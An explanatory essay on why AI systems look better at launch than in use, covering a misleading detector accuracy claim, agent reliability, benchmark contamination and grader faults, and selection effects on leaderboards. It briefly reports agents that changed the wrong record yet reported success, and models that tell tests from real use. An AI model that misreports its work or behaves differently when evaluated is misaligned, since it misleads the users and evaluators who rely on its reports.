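# Why New AI Systems Are Overrated in Early Deployment

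## What overestimating an AI system means

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system first comes into use, its makers, the bodies that approve it and its users must judge how well it works before much independent evidence exists. Those early judgements are sometimes far too high. Until mid-2024 Workado, an Arizona company, advertised a tool as 98.3% accurate at telling whether a person or an AI program had written a text. The US Federal Trade Commission's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025), alleged that this figure came from tests on academic writing, and that the tool scored at best 74.5% on non-academic text, which is what most customers submitted.

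An AI system is overestimated when its claimed or believed performance exceeds its performance under the conditions of use, meaning the people, places, tasks and inputs involved when the system is used in practice. If the claimed or believed success rate is *c* and the rate in use is *p*, the overestimate is *c* − *p*, and a negative result is an underestimate. For Workado's detector, the overestimate is 98.3 − 74.5, or about 24 percentage points. A printed number, a product name, a test score or a demonstration can amount to a capability claim, which is a statement about what a system can do.

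The subtraction only makes sense if both figures measure the same thing. When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it compared the "98 percent" claim with an accuracy of 53 percent on general text. In the complaint, however, 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the model caught, while 74.5% is its accuracy on human and AI texts together. If both figures came from one test with equal numbers of each (the complaint does not give the mix), the model would have judged about 96% of the human texts correctly. Its overall accuracy would then be about 57% if nine out of ten texts came from an AI, and about 92% if one out of ten did. The FTC's comparison with a coin toss would suit a marketer who checks AI drafts, but not an editor who receives mostly human work. The subtraction therefore requires a fixed population, task, date, system version and level of human supervision.

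### Three kinds of system

Supervision is especially important in driver assistance. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). A Level 0 car has no driving automation, though it may brake briefly by itself in an emergency. Level 1 features either steer or control speed. Level 2 features do both, but the driver must supervise at all times. From Level 3 upward, the system does all of the driving while it is on. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over on request. Level 4 systems don't require this, but they work only in certain places or conditions. Level 5 systems have no such limits.

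The SAE levels describe the roles that a design gives the driver and the car, not how well either performs them. As SAE points out, a driver who stops watching the road still has the driver's role and is neglecting it. A Level 2 safety record therefore belongs to the car and driver together, and anyone who reads it as the car's record alone is subtracting figures for two different levels of supervision.

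A clinical prediction model uses facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and test results, to estimate the probability that the patient has or will develop a condition. Examples include the Framingham score for cardiovascular disease and the newer Epic sepsis model, which warns hospital staff of a life-threatening response to infection. The usual difficulty with these models is that the test population differs from the patients they are used for. In *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a guideline for reporting such models, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) ask developers to test on data that represent the patients in whom doctors will use the model. Testing on the population that supplied the training data, called internal validation, does not show how well the model will perform elsewhere. They write that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model".

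Large language models (LLMs) are programs that learn from large amounts of text and write text in reply to requests. An LLM agent is a model that uses tools over many turns to change files or records, adapting to intermediate results, as the AI company Anthropic explains in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. An agent's success rate can vary widely with the task and the model version. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on 507 simulated business requests, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and checked the resulting database records. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 69% of its attempts at retail tasks but only 8% of its attempts at car insurance tasks. Its success rate over the whole set was 32%, compared with 66.5% for the later Claude Opus 5. A firm that tried the older model on refunds and expected the same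 success rate on insurance claims would have overestimated it by about 60 percentage points, even though nobody had told the firm anything false.

### Neighbouring errors

An honest maker can badly overestimate a product, because overestimation, unlike fraud, does not depend on what the speaker knew. The FTC alleged that Workado's claim was false or misleading, or that the company could not substantiate it when it made it. The complaint did not allege that Workado knew the true figure. The company settled and, CyberScoop reported, did not formally acknowledge wrongdoing. A regulator may also object to a claim that was made without evidence but turned out to be right, even though it overestimated nothing.

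Hype about the future is a forecast. If a company announces that next year's model will replace its accountants, there is no performance yet to compare with the claim. The forecast may be wild even if every statement about the present model is correct. Buyers overestimate the present model when they mistake the forecast for a description of what is now on sale.

Over-reliance means trusting a system further than its performance warrants. It is a matter of conduct, and it can occur among people whose beliefs are accurate. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, show this with a model of a worker who chooses whether to hand a task to an AI and how carefully to check the output. In their illustrative settings the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%, and the worker knows both numbers. Success is worth 8 units to the worker and failure costs 6. Take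 a worker who is poor at spotting the AI's mistakes, and for whom doing the task by hand costs 4 units of effort:

- By hand, the worker expects 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 4 = 0.5.
- Handing it over unchecked, at no effort, the worker expects 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1.

The worker delegates. The employer has more at stake (14 for a success, 12 for a failure, and 0.3 of the worker's effort), so delegation lowers its expected value from 6.3 to 4.9. Nobody in this example overestimates the AI, so better information about its accuracy would change nothing, but easier checking or different incentives might.

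A claim can also be accurate when made and wrong later. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in the *International AI Safety Report* that coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Anyone who still quoted the ten-minute figure in February 2026 was underestimating the systems, and the half-hour figure is now dated too. An outdated claim can also overestimate a system. The model behind Workado's detector was trained only on text from ChatGPT, so its accuracy could fall as people turned to other AI programs, even if the detector itself did not change.

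### Errors that lean one way

Individual overestimates are unsurprising, because people misjudge new products in both directions. The stronger claim is that the errors are systematic, meaning that they don't cancel out on average. If half of all launch claims are ten points too high and half are ten points too low, every claim is wrong but the average error is zero. If half are fifteen points too high and half are five points too low, the average error is +5 points, and collecting more claims will not shrink it.

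To show that people overestimate AI systems on average, a researcher needs a set of claims chosen without regard to how they turned out. The Workado case became public because the claim failed. A hundred more cases like it would prove that overestimation happens, but they wouldn't show whether claims are too high on average.

Calibration, a related idea, is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If someone is well calibrated, the things they give a 90% chance of working do work 90% of the time. The term applies both to people's claims about a system and to the probabilities the system produces. Statisticians distinguish calibration from discrimination, which is how well a model separates patients who have a condition from those who don't. A model that doubles every patient's true risk ranks patients as well as one that gets every risk right, but all its estimates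 are too high.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured calibration by asking agents how confident they were after each task. They grouped the tasks by stated confidence and took the absolute difference between confidence and success rate in each group. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated than older ones. However, the absolute difference doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time gets the same score whether it states 90% confidence or 70%. Measuring overestimation therefore requires the signed difference. Calibration scores also depend on a correct answer key. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in one of the two tests. The agents looked better calibrated on the remaining 26, because the faulty tasks had marked some confident, correct work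 as wrong.

### Capability and reliability

Much overestimation comes from the word "can", which may refer to either capability or reliability. Capability is whether a system can succeed at a task at all, while reliability is how consistently it succeeds across repeated and varied attempts. If a system succeeds with probability *p* on each of *k* independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance that all of them succeed is *p*^*k*. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) uses the latter as a measure of reliability. A system that succeeds 80% of the time has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 33% chance of succeeding in all five. A maker who shows only the best of several attempts encourages viewers to mistake the first kind of success for the second.

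Measurements from 2026 show the same spread in real systems. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models five times each on 100 programming tasks written by practising engineers. Li and colleagues ran their models twenty times per task.

| System and test | Single attempt | At least one success | Success every time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, coding, 5 attempts | 26.6% | 47% | 9% | Vrdoljak and colleagues |
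| GPT-6 Astra, coding, 5 attempts | 23.4% | 36% | 15% | Vrdoljak and colleagues |
| Qwen3.8-27B, business requests, 20 attempts | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% | Li and colleagues |

Vrdoljak and colleagues chose tasks that are hard for current models, so the low rates don't indicate how well the models handle everyday programming. The difference between the top two rows is more useful. Someone who can run several attempts and check them all gets more from Claude Opus 5.5, while someone who needs a single attempt to be right may prefer OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is more consistent. Which model a buyer overestimates therefore depends on how they plan to use it.

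Repeated attempts at the same task are not independent, so multiplying single-attempt success rates can exaggerate a system's unreliability as well as reveal it. In the test by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts. If each attempt had been independent, it would have succeeded all twenty times on about 0.03% of the tasks, but it did so on 47.5%. It nearly always completes some tasks and rarely completes others, so users can learn which ones not to give it. The gap between average success and success on every attempt is also smaller when the tasks are easier. In *GRADUS* (2026), the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 90% on a customer service test and 82% when all three runs had to succeed.

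Reliability has also improved more slowly than capability, at least in tests by Rabanser and colleagues. They compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, combining consistency, resistance to small changes in wording or tools, and predictability into one score. Over those 24 months, the score rose moderately on customer service tasks and hardly at all on open-ended research tasks. Two tests are limited evidence, but they suggest that a buyer who assumes a system's reliability has kept pace with its headline accuracy will expect too much.

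### Who judges, and what they see

Developers have the most evidence about a system, including internal test results, failed runs and earlier versions. They lose sales if they claim too little, and customers or lawsuits if they claim too much. But the seller may not be the developer. Norwegian students built the model inside Workado's detector for an undergraduate thesis, tested it on non-academic text and published the disappointing results. Workado had access to those results but, according to the FTC, advertised only the accuracy figure for academic text.

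A certifier is any body that decides whether a system may be sold or used, such as a regulator, a vehicle approval authority or a hospital committee. Its evidence is mainly what applicants submit and what it can test before a deadline. Approving a bad system brings visible harm and blame, while refusing a good one deprives people of benefits they may never know they missed. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", since acting early can lock in rules that don't work and waiting can leave the public exposed. They also report that testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use.

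Users see only their own cases, usually one at a time and often without the right answer. A teacher who runs an essay through a detector gets a verdict but has no easy way to check it. An agent's reply can also mislead the user. Li and colleagues found runs in which the agent changed the wrong record and reported success. Errors may also harm someone other than the user, such as a student accused of cheating because a detector wrongly flagged an essay.

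### Two hard cases

Suppose a hospital buys a model that flags patients at risk of kidney failure, and it performs exactly as the vendor stated. The doctors had already noticed every patient it flags, so nobody's treatment changes. The vendor's score is not an overestimate. Collins and colleagues treat clinical utility as something to evaluate separately from discrimination and calibration, and a model can do well on those two and still be useless. But vendors can also imply claims, and the FTC's complaint covers representations made "expressly or by implication". If the vendor's material led the hospital to expect fewer deaths, the hospital overestimated the model by that entire benefit. If the vendor promised only an accurate flag and the hospital never asked what it would add, the hospital made a poor purchase, but the vendor described the product correctly.

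Suppose a carmaker states accurately, in the manual and on the dashboard, that its Level 2 system needs constant supervision, but after some uneventful months many drivers come to believe they can look away. Those drivers greatly overestimate the system, while the maker does not overestimate it at all. An overestimate is always a particular person's or organization's, so averaging the two would hide who needs correcting. Deciding what the maker has claimed is still difficult, because a product name such as Tesla's "Autopilot" reaches many more drivers than the manual does.

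## Why benchmark scores can overstate usefulness at work

Buyers who can't test an AI system themselves often start from its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, was for a long time the standard benchmark for programming agents. It consists of 500 problems that human programmers have already solved in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent gets the problem report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a change. A grading program runs tests that the agent hasn't seen, some to check that the change solves the problem and others to check that it hasn't broken anything else. By February 2026, the best agents passed the tests for 80.9% of the problems.

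It is tempting to conclude that such an agent can do about 81% of a programmer's bug fixing. That conclusion needs four premises:

- The test measures the ability that the job requires.
- The model did not see the answers in training.
- The grader accepts good work and nothing else.
- The test contains routine and unusual tasks in the same proportions as the job.

Developers can also raise a score by running many tests and publishing the best result. Most of these premises, if false, can make the score either too high or too low.

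### Whether the test measures the right ability

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading research conferences up to 2024. Of these articles, 78.2% defined the ability in question, but the experts judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, which leaves about 41% of the articles with a widely accepted definition. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

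Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Many drew at least some of their questions from convenient data, which can bias scores in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score doesn't predict how the model will handle larger ones.

These figures describe what researchers documented, so a benchmark without a validity argument may still be a good test. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. When two reviewers coded the same article, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement).

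*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) checked validity more directly by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If reasoning tests measure reasoning and knowledge tests measure knowledge, two reasoning tests should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. For capability benchmarks, the rankings were often as similar between tests with different labels as between tests with the same label. This may be because better models tend to be better at everything. Even so, a buyer who sees a high "reasoning" score learns that the model is strong in general but learns little about its reasoning in particular.

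Safety benchmarks labeled as measuring the same thing often ranked models differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, tracked scores on reasoning tests more closely than scores on other bias tests. BBQ is also often the only bias test reported in recent commercial model releases. A buyer could easily read a high BBQ score as evidence of fairness when it mostly reflects skill at answering questions.

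A test can also measure a system's output well when the buyer cares about something else. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 deployments in education, health care, software and law where good scores did not turn into usefulness. Some teaching tools, for instance, helped students finish exercises but not remember the material. Because the collection includes only disappointments, it illustrates how good scores can fail to predict usefulness but can't show how often this happens.

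When a benchmark has poor construct validity, meaning that it measures the intended skill poorly, its score is a less certain guide to how well a model will do a job. The score may be too high or too low, depending on the test. Multiple-choice questions can raise it by rewarding lucky guesses, while a strict answer format can lower it by marking correct answers wrong.

### How answers reach the training data

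Contamination, by contrast, nearly always pushes scores up. It occurs when test questions or answers appear in the text a model learns from. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a search tool for very large collections of web text, traces several routes. Some benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, are taken from the internet. Other benchmarks and online quizzes reuse the questions, and blogs and papers print them as examples. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) adds two routes that arise later in development: sets of practice questions that resemble the test, and deliberate inclusion of test items to climb a leaderboard.

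Developers can search their own training data for benchmark questions. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes one such search, done in November 2026 for a family of open models. The developers broke the items of 208 benchmarks into overlapping sequences of eight words or word fragments, looked for the same sequences in every training document, and removed the matches for the 18 benchmarks on which they reported results. Matches made up no more than 0.026% of documents in any part of the data, but a few hundred documents could hold a whole benchmark. The method also misses paraphrased or translated questions.

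Outsiders usually can't see the training data, so they look for signs of memorization in the model's behaviour. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives a model the first 60% of a question and checks whether it can supply the rest, or even the answer. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes running the same task in separate sessions, on the theory that a model will keep repeating a solution it remembers. But a model would also keep repeating its solution to a simple bug with one obvious fix.

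In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), researchers had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the reference fix, and another model checked that it didn't reveal too much. All three models being questioned could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for certain tasks. Gemini did so from the task's identification number alone. OpenAI published striking examples but no overall rate.

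*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tested models on SWE-bench Verified problems, giving them each task's number and a few hints from the problem report but none of the code. Every model showed some evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the problems and could recall parts of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%. The 18% figure is stronger evidence of leakage because the 65% figure includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, which a programmer who knows the project can often guess. In earlier work summarized in *Cross-Context Verification*, models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, but also up to 53% of the time on material outside it.

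Exposure also differs between models. *E2E-SWE* (2026) asked agents to build whole programs from a specification and measured how much of their code matched the public originals in runs of 12 tokens (words or symbols). Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each exceeded 50% overlap on 24 to 30 tasks, while eight other models never did. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which used different coding tasks, compared successful solutions with the reference fixes and found no sign of word-for-word copying. It also notes that Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 described screening SWE-bench problems for signs of memorization and excluding the suspicious ones from the headline figures.

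A model that remembers an answer might have solved the problem anyway, so none of these rates translates directly into extra points on a benchmark. Experiments that plant test items in training data measure the effect on scores more directly. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), training on reworded test items raised scores on other items from the same benchmark, but not on related benchmarks. In *Hubble* (2025), models trained on items from WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reading, did no better on near-identical variants of those items. The results differ on how far the benefit spreads within a benchmark, but neither shows it reaching the general skill that an employer is paying for.

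### Passing the tests and passing review

Even a pass earned without cheating shows only that the code satisfied the grader. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared the grader of SWE-bench Verified with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. Four maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems and came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (late 2025). The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. For each one, they either accepted it or asked for revisions and gave their main reason.

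Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the grader's pass rate was on average 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the agents passed the grader on about 58% of problems, while the maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. The unadjusted figure is more useful to a manager who wants to know how many changes can go straight into the product, and the adjusted one is better for comparing the agents with human contributors.

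Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the reported problem, despite passing every test. Minor flaws don't fully explain the rejections, because even when METR counted every change that the maintainers judged more than 80% of the way to acceptable, the agents scored only about half as high as they did with the grader.

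METR notes that each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the work after a review. Better elicitation (the prompting, tools and feedback used to draw out a model's best performance) would probably fix many of the problems. The gap therefore measures how far a reader would be misled by taking the score at face value, not the limit of what the models could do. The reviewers also lacked their projects' usual automatic checks and may have recognized some of the old human fixes. However, METR told the reviewers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

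METR also found that maintainers' acceptance rate was rising more slowly than the benchmark score, by 9.6 points a year, but the evidence for this is weak. Among models that led the field when they came out, the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The 24-point gap describes agents from 2024 and 2025, and several generations of models have appeared since the newest one in the study. The gap may help explain METR's earlier finding that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI.

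METR assumed that maintainers would also reject every change that failed the grader. It checked this on 27 problems and found one where valid work had failed the grader.

### Broken tasks and which way they push

OpenAI's findings suggest that tests reject correct solutions more often than that. For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI took the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Often the tests required details that the problem report never mentioned. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name the agent had no reason to choose. In another case, the original fix addressed three separate issues and the tests covered all of them, but the agent was given a description of only one.

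Those 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If they were equally common in METR's three projects, and the agents wrote an acceptable fix for every one but failed the grader each time, the adjusted gap would shrink by about 16 points, still leaving 8. The true correction must be much smaller, since no agent writes acceptable fixes that reliably.

Strict tests can also give contaminated models an advantage. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option with a particular name, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the option from the project's later release notes. An equally skilled model that had not memorized the name would have failed. Such problems account for at most 6.2 points of GPT-5.2's score, but that upper limit exceeds the six-point rise in the top score over the preceding six months.

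OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks. As The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* pointed out, OpenAI may have had a strategic reason, because a contaminated benchmark can inflate its rivals' scores. The top score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI soon audited that benchmark and turned against it too.

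In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4%) broken. In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task and found 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

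Different faults push the score in different directions:

| Fault | Effect on score | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the task doesn't state | Lowers it | 35.5% of the 138 audited SWE-bench Verified problems (OpenAI) |
| Tests check features that the task doesn't mention | Lowers it | 18.8% of the same 138 problems (OpenAI) |
| Instructions mislead the agent or contradict the tests | Lowers it | Found in SWE-Bench Pro (OpenAI) |
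| Tests check too little, so incomplete work passes | Raises it | Main fault in 4.1% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks according to the agents, 9.4% according to the engineers (OpenAI) |
| The task text gives away the solution | Raises it | About a third of successful fixes in a 2024 check of the original SWE-bench (*Cross-Context Verification*) |

The audit of SWE-Bench Pro does not show that 80.3% was too high. A model with that score passes 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Its success rate on the sound tasks could be anywhere from 73%, if it passed every broken task, to 100%, if it passed only 56 of them. The published score could overstate that rate by up to 7 points or understate it by up to 20.

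Later repairs suggest that OpenAI's estimate was, if anything, too low. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), an October revision, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%), though some of the repaired tasks may have been usable before.

Other coding graders also seem to be too strict more often than too lenient. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) judged that 1,091 of 2,265 tasks in a widely used training set had tests that reject valid fixes. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) recorded 28 grader defects found while building another coding test. Of these, 24 rejected good work and two accepted bad work. The researchers had at first blamed the model in almost every case.

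Other kinds of grader can be too lenient. *Veritas* (2026) examined 146 tasks from τ²-bench, a test of customer service agents that compares the final database records with the correct ones. For 33 tasks, the grader accepted work that was close but wrong. For 24 more, the database comparison alone could not distinguish finished work from no work at all. Lenient graders are a bigger problem when an agent may try repeatedly until something passes, because each extra attempt is another chance for bad work to pass.

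If most faults in coding benchmarks lower scores, the large gap that METR found must have another source. Badly organized code can pass a sound test because the test checks only what the code does. Fixing every broken task would not remove the part of the gap that comes from such code.

### When the task mix differs from the job

Suppose a tool succeeds on 90% of routine tasks and 40% of unusual ones. On a benchmark where 80% of the tasks are routine, it scores 80% (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40). In an office where only 40% of the tasks are routine, it succeeds on 60% (0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 40). The benchmark score is 20 points too high for that office, even if every question is fair and the grader makes no mistakes.

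In the National Bureau of Economic Research paper *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans shows more generally that losses at work exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when an organization's most common tasks are those the system handles worst. With two kinds of task, the overestimate is the benchmark's share of routine work minus the office's share, multiplied by the difference in success rates. In the example, this is (0.8 − 0.4) × (90 − 40) = 20 points. A benchmark can just as easily underestimate success at work. An office with 95% routine work would see a success rate of 87.5% from the same tool, compared with 80% on the benchmark.

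*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) presents an earlier version of the argument and gives a reason to expect overestimates. It compares an AI system to a bridge whose pylons are the things the system knows. Between pylons the system has to guess, and long spans are more dangerous than short ones. If the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. An inspector who allows an average of 6 metres would approve the bridge if they counted each span once, but reject it if they weighted the spans by distance walked.

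A benchmark that takes one question from each area of work is like the inspector who measures each span of the bridge once. In the model, users' average error is the benchmark's multiplied by 1 + *CV*², where *CV* is the standard deviation of the span lengths divided by their mean. This factor is 1.36 for the bridge, and 2 if the pylons are placed at random. Adding more pylons shortens every span but doesn't change the factor, so a better AI system can still disappoint people relative to its score.

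This result depends on the assumption that the system knows least about the largest areas of work. But developers have good reason to train hardest on what customers ask for most. Where they succeed, the benchmark will understate the system's usefulness. The later paper's condition is safer because it leaves the direction of the benchmark's error to be measured.

Agent benchmarks poorly match the mix of tasks people do at work. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, mapped 43 agent benchmarks onto 1,016 US occupations. The benchmark tasks were heavily concentrated in computer and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management made up 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work 0.3%, even though most work in both fields is done on computers. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers favour fields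 where instructions are easy to write and answers are easy to check.

That preference probably makes scores overstate how well AI systems do at work in general. Developers can also train models more easily in fields where answers can be checked automatically, so models are likely to be strongest in the fields with the most benchmarks. A mapping of tasks to occupations can't establish this, since it contains no success rates for the neglected fields. Broader benchmarks reduce the problem. GDPval, which OpenAI built with hundreds of experts from many occupations, had the widest coverage of the 43. But Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), which uses GDPval as its example, still calls the attempt to predict job automation from benchmarks "fundamentally flawed".

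Gans proposes that providers publish scores for each category of task, so that an organization can apply its own weights. The office in the example could then calculate its 60% score before buying the tool. It could also give the tool only the routine tasks and get 90% on those, which makes the tool more useful than either overall score suggests.

### What rankings can still tell a buyer

Buyers often need to choose between systems, and benchmarks can help them do so even when the scores overstate how well each system will perform. If a benchmark inflates two models' scores by 20 points each, the difference between them is still correct. METR says explicitly that it is not arguing against using benchmarks to compare models. Desai and colleagues found that different capability tests rank models in much the same order, so the choice of test matters less. Comparisons work best when one organization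 runs every model under the same conditions, as the Center for AI Safety does in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

The defence is strongest for large differences. A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points from the choice of tasks alone, so a lead of a point or two means little. Such small leads are now common. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 were highly saturated, meaning that the top systems' scores were too close to separate them well. Contamination can also change the ranking, because it can raise some models' scores more than others'. The defence hardly applies to safety benchmarks, which often rank the same models differently.

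Even an accurate benchmark ranking can reverse when the mix of tasks changes. Suppose one tool succeeds on 90% of routine tasks and 40% of unusual ones, while a second succeeds on 80% of routine tasks and 70% of unusual ones. On a benchmark where 80% of tasks are routine, the first tool scores 80% and the second scores 78%. In an office where only 40% of tasks are routine, the first tool succeeds 60% of the time and the second succeeds 74% of the time.

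## Selected results and staged demonstrations

Even if a benchmark had none of these faults and every score were right on average, a buyer who picked the highest-scoring system would tend to be disappointed. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for anyone who estimates the value of several options and takes the one that looks best. Luck affects every estimate, and the top option has probably had more good luck than the rest.

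### The optimizer's curse

Suppose ten AI systems each have a true success rate of 60%, and a tester measures each with a standard error of 3 points, roughly what a test of 270 tasks gives. The highest of ten independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the top system's average score is 60 + 1.54 × 3, or about 64.6%. Anyone who expects 64.6% from that system overestimates it by 4.6 points, even though the tester made no mistakes and hid nothing.

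*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof that the effect does not depend on the systems being equally good. A system's overestimate is its score minus its true success rate. The winner scores at least as high as the system that is really best, and its true success rate is no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. If scores are right on average, the best system's overestimate averages zero, so the winner's averages zero or more. It averages more than zero whenever luck could put a worse system on top.

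The size of the excess depends on the number of options and how much they differ. It averages 0.85 standard errors with three equal options and about two with 30, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. If the true values of three options are one standard error apart, the average falls to 0.54, and if they are three standard errors apart, it falls to 0.07. These two figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of a simulation error in their paper, which had reported 0.22 instead of 0.54. The excess also shrinks if all the systems answer the same questions, because an easy set of questions helps them all. If the ten systems' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the winner's excess would be about 3.3 points instead of 4.6.

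Selection can make a system look better than it is even when no seller does anything wrong. If ten companies each run one fair test and publish the result, the selection happens when a buyer chooses the top score or a journalist writes only about the winner.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as uncertain and combine it with what one would have expected beforehand. In its simplest form, this pulls every score toward the group average:

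corrected score = average + *B* × (score − average), where *B* = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here σ is the standard error of each score, and τ is the standard deviation of the systems' true success rates. A tester can estimate τ² by subtracting σ² from the variance of the observed scores. If all ten systems are equal, τ is zero and every corrected score is the average, 60%. If τ is 3 points, *B* is 0.5. The winner then scores about 66.5% on average, and the formula corrects this to 63.3%, which is the average true success rate of such winners.

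If every score has the same standard error, the correction lowers the buyer's expectations without changing the ranking. It can change the buyer's choice when some scores are noisier than others, because a slightly lower score from a much larger test may be more reliable.

The formula works only if the group average is a sensible guess for each member. AI systems improve fast, so pulling a new model's score toward the average of last year's models could make it too low. The formula also doesn't correct errors shared by every score. If leaked answers raised all ten scores by 10 points, the average would also be 10 points too high. The formula requires the losing scores too, which a developer may never publish.

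A simpler remedy is to choose a model on one set of tasks and report its score on a fresh set. The reported score is then right on average, because the luck that helped the model win does not carry over. But the developer can't use the tasks saved for the second test to choose the model.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard launched in 2023, ranks language models by popular vote. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead over another is expected to win about 64% of the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests and found that some developers had tested many unreleased variants and published only the score of the one they chose to release. Meta tested 27 variants in March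 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Google tested ten between January and March, and academic laboratories tested none.

To test how much repeated entry helps, the researchers entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, on LMArena's leaderboard twice without telling the operators. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but ordinary noise is enough to cause the optimizer's curse. The margins were about 21 points either way. If they are 95% intervals, the standard error was about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average.

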